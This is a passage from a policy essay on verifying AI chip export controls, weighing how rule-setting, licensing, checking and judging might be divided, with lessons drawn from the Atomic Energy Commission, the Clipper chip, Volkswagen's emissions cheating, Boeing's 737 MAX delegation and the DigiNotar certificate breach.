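Arms-control treaties reduced this risk by protecting satellite surveillance. From 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The United States and China could make the same promise about data centres, and add a right to visit suspicious buildings at short notice. Chinese and American officials would probably object equally strongly to the other side's inspectors choosing which of their military buildings to visit.

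### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started to discuss AI risks, but have not announced any plan to inspect each other's chips. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to restart official AI talks, which had not been held since 2024. But only Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

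American officials wanted a working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. Instead, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI at a September meeting that also covered trade and other issues. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls.

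Later that month the two countries agreed to set up the warning channel and hold regular talks, the next in November, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported. On 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

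After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this will work. Chip evidence would do little to help check the agreement, because it can't show whether an officer approved a strike.

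Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres. This makes it harder to persuade Beijing to cooperate on chip verification, because officials there would reasonably suspect that any list of China's chips would help Washington enforce its controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

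Researchers and companies are further ahead. In July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, a post by amodo, a company that builds verification hardware. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into claims that each could check, and how they could develop verification tools in a way both trusted.

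Joint research would require less of either government than inspections would. American and Russian scientists jointly built and tested prototype warhead detectors before any treaty required them. The prototypes never entered service because the two governments did not sign an agreement that would have used them.

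## Should one body write the rules, issue the licences and check the evidence?

Most of the proposals so far already share out the work. CSET would have a certified company time the chips' replies while BIS enforced the rules, and the US-Chinese designs require several signatures. "Who should verify?" may therefore need a separate answer for each of five jobs:

- **Setting rules:** deciding where chips may go, what they may do and which firmware they may run, which includes approving the reference values.
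- **Vouching for chips:** certifying that a key belongs to a genuine chip, and revoking the certificate if someone steals the key.
- **Licensing:** issuing, renewing or refusing operating licences.
- **Checking:** comparing attestations with the reference values and timing the chips' replies.
- **Judging:** deciding whether a failed check amounts to a violation, and punishing it.

One organisation can do several of these jobs safely, but some combinations invite abuse.

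### Dangerous combinations

Checking the evidence and issuing licences are the worst two roles to combine in one body. A body that does both can refuse a chip's next operating licence because of a mistaken or malicious verdict, stopping the chip before anyone else has seen the evidence. If the verifier can only report a failure, the chip's owner has time to dispute it.

Several proposals link licensing to checking the evidence. CNAS suggested using operating licences to enforce the rules when an owner had acquired a chip illegally or refused a legally required check. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which a chip would get its next licence only after auditors had received evidence that its use met the rules. An auditor that lost the evidence, or pretended to, could then stop the chip without ever finding that the owner had broken the rules. It would be safer for someone else to decide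 on the licence after seeing both the auditor's verdict and the evidence.

It is also risky for one body to both set the rules and check the evidence, because it could change the list of reference values without anyone noticing. It could add the hash of a doctored firmware version, pass a favoured company's chips for a week, and then delete the hash. An outsider who saw only the current list would find nothing wrong. The remedy is to publish every version of the list, signed and dated, so that others can keep copies.

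Many regulators both set rules and judge violations. This is tolerable if an independent court can overturn their decisions, but the Chip Security Act would leave courts little role.

### One failed check under three arrangements

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company buys 1,000 GPUs for a data centre in Johor, and each GPU needs a new operating licence every 30 days. (The Chip Security Act would not require such licences.) On day 20, one chip takes 30 ms to respond to a server in Singapore, while the other 999 take 2 ms. The slow chip could be up to 3,000 km from Singapore, far enough to be in mainland China. But a technician may have sent its traffic by a longer route.

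| Job | Government does everything | Chipmaker does everything | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Commerce | Nvidia, through its sales contracts | Commerce |
| Vouching for chips | Commerce, from its own register of chip keys | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Licensing | Commerce | Nvidia | Any two of Commerce, a Malaysian agency and a third party acceptable to both |
| Checking | Commerce | Nvidia | An accredited auditor |
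| Judging | Commerce | Nvidia, by refusing support or future sales | Commerce, with appeals to an outside panel |

Nobody has built any of these systems, so the times that follow are only illustrative.

**If the government does everything,** an official at BIS sees the slow reply first. BIS can compare it with shipping records and intelligence, and could decide that day not to renew the licence. The chip would stop ten days later, and the owner might not know why. Under current export rules, most appeals against licensing decisions go to the under secretary who heads BIS, so the owner would be appealing to the bureau that made the decision. If BIS ignored the slow reply to protect a trade deal, nobody outside the government would have a record of it.

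**If the chipmaker does everything,** Nvidia's staff see the reply and phone the customer. They could clear up a routing mistake within hours by timing the chip again. If the customer has no good explanation, Nvidia decides whether to renew the licence and, unless the law requires a report, whether to tell Commerce. Commerce might therefore never find out. The customer could complain to Nvidia and then presumably go to the court or arbitrator named in the sales contract, but that could take months, and the chip would have stopped long before then.

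**If the work is divided,** the auditor repeats the test from another server and asks Nvidia whether the chip has come back for repair. The next day it sends the signed timings to Commerce, the Malaysian agency and the owner. The owner has five days to explain or to show the chip to an inspector, and Commerce reaches a decision about a week after the failed check. Commerce can fine the owner. To stop the chip, it also has to persuade one of the other two signatories to refuse renewal, because any two signatures are enough to renew. The owner can take the timings to the appeal panel, which might need another two weeks.

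The divided system gives an honest owner the best protection, but a smuggler gets up to three weeks of extra use. This hardly matters for one chip, but in that time, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do about 70% of the computing needed to reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Shorter licences would limit the damage but give honest owners less time to appeal. In the Johor case, the licence would expire before the panel had decided, so the signatories would need a way to renew a licence briefly during a dispute.

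### The break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission

In both the government-run and the divided arrangement, Commerce would judge violations while also promoting chip exports. The United States once combined similar roles in nuclear power. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to license the stations as safe.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work, describes a 1956 dispute in its own history. That year, a group of electricity companies applied to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman told Congress he planned to attend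 the ground-breaking ceremony.

The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report. In August it approved construction by three to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before the reactor started. One commissioner who voted in favour said the AEC would not ordinarily do this, but that waiting might delay "a very important program".

Congressional staff then considered splitting the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress instead made the AEC publish its advisers' reports on reactor applications and hold public hearings.

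The AEC still hid other evidence. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through a break in the model's cooling system without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that real reactors were unsafe. But the AEC withheld the results even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, partly because the results might slow the licensing of new plants.

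According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies by 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) records that President Ford signed the law that October. The NRC and a separate energy research agency opened the following January.

The new regulator also needed its own experts. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), a report on the bill, noted that only 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff worked on regulation. The original bill would have made the regulator rely on the research agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The committee considered the separation incomplete without in-house researchers, so it amended the bill to provide them.

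BIS would have a similar problem if Congress moved it out of Commerce. It would no longer share a boss with the officials who promote exports, but it would still depend on Nvidia for reference values until it had engineers who could examine the firmware. Congress also took 18 years after the Michigan dispute to split the AEC. Separating the jobs would probably be easier before a chip verifier has a large staff and budget to defend.

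### Why splitting Clipper's keys did not win people over

In April 1993, the US government announced the Clipper chip, which Nvidia has cited as a warning against kill switches. The chip was designed to scramble phone calls while letting police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had a unique key that could unlock its calls, and the government split a copy of this key between NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury.

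Splitting the key between two agencies was mathematically sound. Suppose that a chip's key is 1011. The first agency holds a random number of the same length, such as 0110. The second holds 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ and a 0 wherever they match. Together the agencies can reconstruct the key, but either number alone is compatible with all 16 possible keys. The actual numbers had 80 binary digits. NIST (1994) was therefore right to tell the Senate that one component "provides no information" about the key.

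Few people bought Clipper devices. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that by early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 of its secure phone devices, some of them without Clipper. The Clipper-only model sold mainly to US government customers.

Splitting the keys between two agencies protected users against a thief or a corrupt official at one of them, but not against the government as a whole, because both agencies answered to the president. The agencies followed internal procedures that gave users no enforceable rights and that a later administration could have changed in secret. They also did not have to investigate whether a wiretap was lawful, as long as the official requesting the key certified that it was. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a 1996 warning that the wrong technology could let a bad future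 government watch every move its opponents made. Such a government could order both agencies to hand over their key components.

Foreign buyers had even less reason for confidence. NIST conceded some might avoid Clipper because the United States would keep access. It also said officials were looking for alternative key holders outside the Cabinet departments. This change might have reassured some Americans, but probably few foreigners if the new holders were still under US law.

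Clipper had other problems, so its failure does not show that splitting keys is useless. Its encryption method was secret, so most experts could not check it for flaws, and customers could buy other products that gave the government no access. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, so they might accept more intrusive controls.

But the same objection would apply to operating licences. If the US Commerce and Treasury departments both had to sign each licence, Malaysia would still be dealing with one government. Dividing the authority would matter to Malaysia only if the US government did not control enough signatories to block a licence.

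### The costs of dividing the work

When several organisations share a job, each can assume that another is handling a problem. In the Johor example, the auditor knows that the chip replied slowly, Nvidia knows whether it has come back for repair, and Commerce has the export records. An August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), put the duty to notify on companies with export licences. But a licence holder might be a server builder that never sees the chip's response times, so someone else would have to tell it first. CSET's proposal to make one entity responsible for each chip would help, even if other organisations did parts of the work.

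Every handover also takes time, which gives attackers longer to use a newly discovered flaw. Requiring several signatures makes a licence harder to forge. But giving several organisations a copy of every chip's location makes those locations easier to steal, because a spy needs only one copy. The auditor should therefore share the evidence on failed checks, which others need to review, but not the whole register.

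An organisation can also be formally responsible for a job but depend on another to do it. In 1987 Congress made NIST responsible for the security of civilian government computers, partly to keep the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, from controlling that work. NIST issued the Clipper standard, but the NSA had developed both the concept and the secret encryption method.

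Commerce could end up in the same position if it wrote a rule requiring new firmware, since Nvidia would have to sign the firmware. But Petrie and Aarne point out that several companies make the components around an AI chip, and some of those components might be able to run the checks instead. If Nvidia refused, Commerce might be able to get help from a maker of network controllers.

Given these drawbacks, it is better to separate a few important jobs than to give every job its own organisation. Keeping the licence keys from the verifier is worth some delay, because a verifier that held them could both invent a failure and stop the chip. One body can set the rules and judge violations if chip owners can appeal to an independent body.

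### What cryptography can enforce

Cryptography can enforce some of these separations, but law has to do the rest.

| Separation | What cryptography can enforce | What depends on law |
|---|---|---|
| Checking from licensing | Chips ignore licences signed with the verifier's key | Whether the licence issuer reviews a verdict or simply obeys it |
| Licensing by several parties | Chips reject a licence with too few signatures | Whether the signatories are independent of one another |
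| Setting rules from checking | A signed, dated list reveals later changes to anyone who kept a copy | Whether the rule-setter must publish every version |
| Vouching from checking | A verifier without the root key cannot certify a false chip | Whether the endorser certifies only genuine chips |
| Checking from judging | A signature proves what the verifier reported | Who must act on the report, by when, and who hears appeals |

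Even the cryptographic rules may not be permanent, because in Petrie and Aarne's design an update could change the rules for accepting future updates. If three governments had to approve each update, they could together approve one that left the decision to a single government. Designers could permanently set the number of required signatures in hardware, but then nobody could correct a bad choice.

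Encryption can also limit who reads sensitive records. The National Research Council describes a 1990s alternative to Clipper in which each message carried its own key, encrypted so that only an outside centre could unlock it. The centre would do so when it received a valid request, and it never held users' keys. Chips could protect their usage records in the same way. The auditor would store the encrypted records, and a separate body would unlock only those relevant to an investigation.

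Investigators could still misuse the records after reading them. O'Gara and colleagues call for limits on how outsiders obtain and act on information from chips. Encryption can help limit access, but only law can forbid Commerce from using an investigation's records in a trade negotiation.

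## Can evidence controlled by the manufacturer be trusted? Volkswagen and Boeing

Even if several organisations share the work, Nvidia will probably keep writing its chips' firmware and certifying their keys, so some of the evidence will come from a company that could lose money by telling the truth. Car and aircraft regulators have relied on manufacturers' own evidence for decades and have been misled in different ways. Volkswagen built cars that met emissions limits only during a test. Some Boeing employees whose job was to act for the regulator kept quiet about problems with the 737 MAX.

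### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

In a standard US emissions test, a car drives in place on a set of rollers called a dynamometer. It follows a published schedule of speeds, which manufacturers know in advance. In a 2017 statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted using software that recognised this schedule. During a test, the engine ran in a mode that met the US limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), pollutants that damage the lungs. On the road, it ran in a mode that weakened the emission controls, and NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

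Volkswagen used the software for commercial reasons. In 2006 it was designing a diesel engine for American buyers, and supervisors realised the engine could not meet the emissions limits due in 2007 and still sell well. When engineers objected to the software that autumn, a supervisor told them to carry on and, in substance, not to get caught.

Around 2012, parts began failing in some cars. Engineers suspected that the software was keeping these cars in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and added a check for steering wheel movement, because drivers don't turn the wheel during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen also installed the new version during maintenance on cars it had already sold, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

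US regulators let Volkswagen run its own certification tests and accepted a signed statement with the results. According to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019), US authorities repeat 15% of manufacturers' tests, choosing some at random and others by risk. But independent testers would not have caught the fraud by repeating the same test, because Volkswagen's software responded to the test regardless of who ran it.

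Seven makers of truck engines had already settled similar US charges in 1998 for more than a billion dollars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*.

### Who tested the cars in Europe

Europe used outside testers, but the carmakers chose them. A carmaker could apply to any of 28 national authorities for approval valid across the EU, according to the campaign group Transport & Environment (2016). The authorities accredited companies, called technical services, to carry out or witness the tests.

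A European Parliament inquiry, cited by the European Court of Auditors, found that these authorities and technical services earned a significant part of their revenue from fees and did only the minimum checks the law required. Most tests took place in the carmakers' own laboratories, where a company could rehearse many times before inviting a technical service to the final test. Gujarat's pollution auditors, whom the factories also chose and paid, had similar incentives. Volkswagen eventually admitted that its software was in 11 million cars worldwide.

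### Three cars and a $70,000 contract

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, uncovered the gap while investigating whether diesels could be clean in everyday driving. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who valued the contract at about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

The engineers fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on varied routes in California. They also drove one nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. Two of the three were also tested on a dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, according to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*. On the road, one Volkswagen exceeded the NOx limit by 15 to 35 times and the other by 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated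 levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit, which suggested that a diesel could pass the test without being rigged.

These results revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. Volkswagen learned of them in March 2014 and spent more than a year blaming the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical faults. California's regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. It also held up approval of Volkswagen's larger diesels until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, said that they did not have the same problem. Audi falsely said so in March 2015, and the regulator approved the diesels the next day.

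Volkswagen admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to certify its 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee defied instructions and told California's regulator that software in some cars treated emissions differently during tests. The company formally admitted this two weeks later, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation on 18 September (EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). About 585,000 cars in the United States had the software.

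The road test succeeded because it measured the exhaust directly, in conditions the software did not recognise as a test. A tiny sample was enough because Volkswagen had installed the software in every car of the affected models.

### What the European reform achieved

The EU now tests new models on public roads as well as in the laboratory. Carmakers must disclose any software that changes how the emission controls work, and authorities must test some cars already in use. The European Commission can test cars itself, withdraw a model's approval and fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. Recognised outside groups can also run tests.

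Governments softened parts of the reform. The first road limit for diesels was 168 mg of NOx per km, about twice the laboratory limit and well above the 128 mg the Commission had proposed. The European Court of Auditors calculated that the minimum number of market checks would require the Netherlands to test only three cars' emissions a year.

Even so, emissions fell sharply. For *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed cars in Slovenia with instruments in 2011, 2017 and 2023. They found that diesels approved under the new road tests emitted 86% less NOx than those approved just before. According to TU Dresden (2025), roadside measurements across Europe also show that the road tests brought diesel NOx into line with requirements.

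Official checks now find few problems. The Joint Research Centre's *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2024) reports that the Commission's scientists found no failures in standard laboratory and road tests in 2023, though one car failed a durability test. In Britain, no manufacturer reported a failure in 2025 from its own tests of cars in use, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *ISC annual report 2025* (2025). The manufacturers' reports are weak evidence, since Volkswagen also reported compliance in 2014. The Slovenian and roadside measurements are more convincing because carmakers did not run them.

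The reform came too late for cars already on the road. The ICCT estimates that in 2025 Europeans were still driving 16 million diesels with suspicious emissions, including 11 million with extreme emissions. Volkswagen recalled more than 8 million cars in the EU, mostly to change their software. But when motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars, NOx emissions had fallen by only 25% on average.

High emissions do not prove that a carmaker broke the law. In July 2026 a London court largely rejected claims that five other carmakers had used illegal software, as Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* (2026) reports. Carmakers can also legally design a car to do well in a test. The Joint Research Centre found that, even under the new rules, one diesel's NOx rose at high altitude because its software switched off one of the emission controls. The national authority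 had approved this in principle.

### How Boeing employees came to act for the regulator

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate tests, inspections and the issuing of certificates to private individuals and companies. Boeing has held a broad authorisation of this kind since 2009. About 1,500 of its employees could approve work on the FAA's behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them.

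The FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

Boeing first described MCAS to the FAA as a minor system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, able to move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act repeatedly on a faulty reading from a single sensor. Some FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the FAA engineers responsible for certification and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not.

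Boeing wanted to keep that training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed time in a simulator. The FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system. Prosecutors charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

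In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two MAX flights, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A House committee that investigated the crashes found that Boeing's delegates had failed to pass on warnings. In a 2012 simulation, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result catastrophic. At least four delegates knew about the test result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the delegates who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

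The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's system did not give its delegates enough independence. The FAA could misunderstand MCAS without anyone falsifying a test, because Boeing changed the design after the FAA had formed its view of it, and the delegates who knew about the danger worked for the company that wanted approval.

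### The 2020 reform and the missing bolts

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each delegate individually and introduced fines for companies that interfere with delegates' work. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must review the assumptions behind new safety-critical features before it delegates their approval.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation of the delegates' management had made retaliation harder. But managers could still affect delegates' pay and their chances of being laid off.

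In January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel to allow a repair, then put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. They made no record of removing it, so nobody knew to inspect it afterwards. Accident investigators blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its workers, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

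This happened even though the FAA had taken back the final approval and had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX since 2019. Its inspectors could not look for a repair problem that was missing from Boeing's records. BIS would have the same problem if it took over Nvidia's verifier but still relied on Nvidia to report firmware changes.

The FAA has since expanded its delegation to Boeing again. It renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years from June 2025, and that September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some planes, in alternate weeks. The same month, it proposed $3.1 million in fines for earlier violations. The FAA said that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a delegate to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the delegate had found that it did not meet the standards.

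### The defence of delegation

The practical case for delegation is that a regulator cannot do all the work itself. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that replacing the delegates would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Boeing's engineers also know its aircraft better than a government inspector could. In January 2020 a committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary endorsed delegation and doubted that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would have made it safer.

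The safety record also seems to support delegation. Between February 2009 and January 2025, US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person. Manufacturers' employees had approved much of the work on the airlines' planes, so most of the approvals must have been good enough.

Planes can fly safely even when the manufacturer's reports to the regulator are inaccurate, because pilots, maintenance crews and backup systems prevent many mistakes from becoming crashes. On most MAX planes, for example, a warning that two sensors disagreed did not work. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and, with a delegate's agreement, planned to fix it in 2020, but did not tell the FAA until after the first crash. Thousands of flights landed safely in the meantime. No government has certified a comparable fleet of modern airliners without the manufacturer's help, so nobody can say how much safer or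 slower that would be.

When several European governments retested diesel cars on the road after the Volkswagen scandal, almost all the recent models exceeded the NOx limit by a wide margin, though all had passed the official test. Some of the excess was legal, but approval clearly gave the public little information about what the cars emitted.

Aviation probably has the better record because an aircraft maker cannot hide a crash, which brings investigators, lawsuits and cancelled orders. Nobody can see NOx, and no driver suffers because of one car's emissions. A diverted chip is more like excess emissions than a crash, since it may run undetected in a Chinese data centre for years. Aviation's record is therefore weak evidence that delegation would work for chips.

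### Reporting on customers and reporting on oneself

Volkswagen and Boeing were reporting on their own products, whereas Nvidia reports mainly on its customers when it checks for smuggling, so it has less reason to fear accurate findings.

| | Volkswagen and Boeing | Nvidia checking its customers | Google or Huawei checking chips it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct is at issue | The manufacturer's | The customer's | The manufacturer's |
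| Cost of an honest bad report | A redesign, a delay or lost sales | A customer, and possibly a scandal | Penalties, or the end of its own project |
| Easiest way to cheat | Design for the test, or withhold a finding | Avoid looking closely | Write firmware that under-reports use |
| How a false report comes to light | Road tests for cars, crashes for aircraft | A smuggler's arrest, or never | An outside measurement, or never |

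This weakens the comparison with Volkswagen in the case of smuggling. Nvidia has no engineering problem that it can solve by letting a customer divert chips, and it has fairly strong incentives to be honest while demand exceeds supply. Its staff are more likely to be careless than to actively help a smuggler, which would require them to falsify records or copy keys for someone else's benefit.

Nvidia would still be responsible for reporting security flaws in its own chips. If its engineers discovered that owners could extract a chip's identity key, telling BIS might halt exports of that model, while quietly fixing the flaw in the next generation would cost much less. Boeing similarly knew about its faulty warning and put off fixing it. Requiring Nvidia to report security flaws within days, and legally protecting employees who report them themselves, would address this better than a general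 promise of honesty.

The comparison is much closer when the chipmaker also runs the chips. If Google had to report how much computing its own chips did, it could write a meter that counted correctly during an audit and undercounted at other times. Attestation would not reveal this, because Google would publish the reference values. Like Volkswagen, Google could distribute the change in a routine update.

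### What could serve as the road test

An equivalent for chips would have to measure something that the chipmaker could not easily adjust for the test. Surprise inspections come closest for finding missing chips, because an inspector on site does not have to rely on Nvidia's database.

Landmark servers run by an independent operator would test a chip's location by timing its replies. The chip's firmware can easily recognise a location check but cannot speed up the signal. To fake a location, a dishonest chipmaker would have to put a copied or falsely certified key in a machine near the server. Inspectors could look for this by visiting some of the chips that had answered and confirming that each key belonged to the chip in the rack.

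An outside laboratory could also choose chips at random from data centres and take them apart, much as West Virginia's engineers tested cars already in use. If a chipmaker had put a hidden function in every chip, a handful of samples would contain it, though finding it would take far more skill than measuring exhaust. Detecting smuggling would require a much larger sample because it affects few chips.

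Usage meters are the easiest mechanism to test in a way that misses cheating. An auditor might run a calculation of known size on a chip and compare the meter's count with the right answer, but the firmware could be written to recognise a standard calculation, as Volkswagen's software recognised the dynamometer. The auditor would do better to use samples of customers' real work, or to measure the chips' electricity use from outside. A thousand H100s draw roughly 700 kW at full power and far less when idle. If the meters showed little activity while the auditor's own sensor showed 600 kW going to the chips, the auditor would know there was a discrepancy to investigate without inspecting the firmware.

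A discrepancy is useful only if the regulator can get the manufacturer to explain it. US regulators got an explanation from Volkswagen by threatening to keep its next models off the market, a threat they could carry out because Americans had plenty of other cars to buy. BIS could threaten to stop exports of Nvidia's next generation of chips, but far fewer companies could supply substitutes, and both Nvidia and the officials who promote its exports would resist.

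## Can outsiders catch a dishonest or careless verifier? Web certificates and public logs

Engineers at West Virginia University caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions because they could measure a car's exhaust without the company's help. Outsiders can also check the organisations that issue web certificates, because those organisations record almost all the certificates they issue in public logs. If chip verifiers had to keep similar logs, the choice of verifier might matter less, because a false verdict or a secret firmware version would leave a trace that others could find.

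### Any authority can vouch for any site

A browser comes with a list of certificate authorities that it trusts. When someone visits their bank's website, the browser accepts the site's certificate if it leads back to any authority on the list. An authority should check that an applicant controls the site before issuing a certificate. Browsers generally don't limit which sites an authority can certify, so a Dutch authority isn't restricted to Dutch sites. Mozilla's Firefox browser had 54 authorities on its list in 2011, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. An attacker who wanted to impersonate Google could target the weakest of them.

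In 2011, someone broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority that issued certificates for private websites and for the Dutch government. The intruder reached its web servers on 17 June and made the first false certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, identifies at least 531 false certificates. The firm's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), lists Google, Facebook, Skype and the CIA among the names on them.

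DigiNotar found some of the false certificates on 19 July, after it repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against its office records. It revoked them but kept the break-in secret, and it missed a certificate valid for all of Google's sites. In August an attacker used that certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The attacker could have read the victims' email and stolen their passwords.

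A Gmail user in Iran exposed the interception on 28 August by posting a browser warning on a Google help forum. The warning appeared because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A false certificate for most other sites would not have triggered one.

DigiNotar's records were little help in working out the damage. The company kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. The false Google certificate did not appear in the records. Until 1 September, DigiNotar's revocation service returned "good" for any certificate the company had not specifically revoked, including ones it didn't know existed. The investigators then made the service reject everything except known valid certificates. A chip verifier should likewise accept only keys it knows to be valid, since a list of revoked keys cannot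 include a forged key that nobody has noticed.

### A government that depended on DigiNotar

On 3 September the Dutch government announced it could not guarantee the security of its own websites and took over DigiNotar's operations. According to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by IEEE Spectrum, the government told citizens to go back to pen and paper when dealing with the state. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September.

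The government relied on an accredited auditor to check DigiNotar. Dirkx (2012), in *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a report by the government's audit service, found that these audits were always announced in advance and that officials paid little attention to how thorough the auditor had been. The latest audit report dated from March 2011, three months before the break-in. Officials also did not know how many DigiNotar certificates the government used or what it used them for.

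This dependence delayed the removal of DigiNotar. Microsoft agreed to hold back a Windows update in the Netherlands for a week so that Dutch organisations could replace their certificates. IViR, an information-law institute in Amsterdam, pointed out that the delay meant accepting transactions that an attacker might have compromised.

### How browser makers removed Symantec and Entrust

Browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust, and no government has to approve their decisions. They agree minimum standards with the authorities through an industry group, then add policies of their own. Google's policy for Chrome requires an authority's value to users to exceed the risk of continuing to trust it. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration only on 14 September, after most browser makers had dropped the company.

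Removing Symantec, one of the largest authorities, took much longer. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion forum drew attention to suspicious Symantec certificates, including some that the sites' owners had not requested (Böck, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, 2017). According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations' security was deficient.

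Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest that October, 21 months after the forum post. The delay gave websites time to get new certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Entrust in 2024, although there was no known break-in or attack. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Google announced its decision on 27 June and gave websites until 11 November. Chrome rejected certificates that Entrust issued after that date but accepted older ones until they expired. Mozilla also stopped trusting new Entrust certificates. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust's Todd Wilkinson called Google's decision disappointing but wrote that the company understood what had led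 to it.

These removals were possible because a website can replace its certificate cheaply, often within minutes, and because browser updates reach most users quickly. Removing Symantec took longer because cutting it off at once would have triggered browser warnings on a large number of legitimate sites. An authority with many customers therefore has more time to misbehave, even after everyone agrees that it should be removed.

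### How a certificate log works

DigiNotar's failure encouraged the development of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. Three Google engineers described the original version in an experimental internet standard (Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*). It works as follows:

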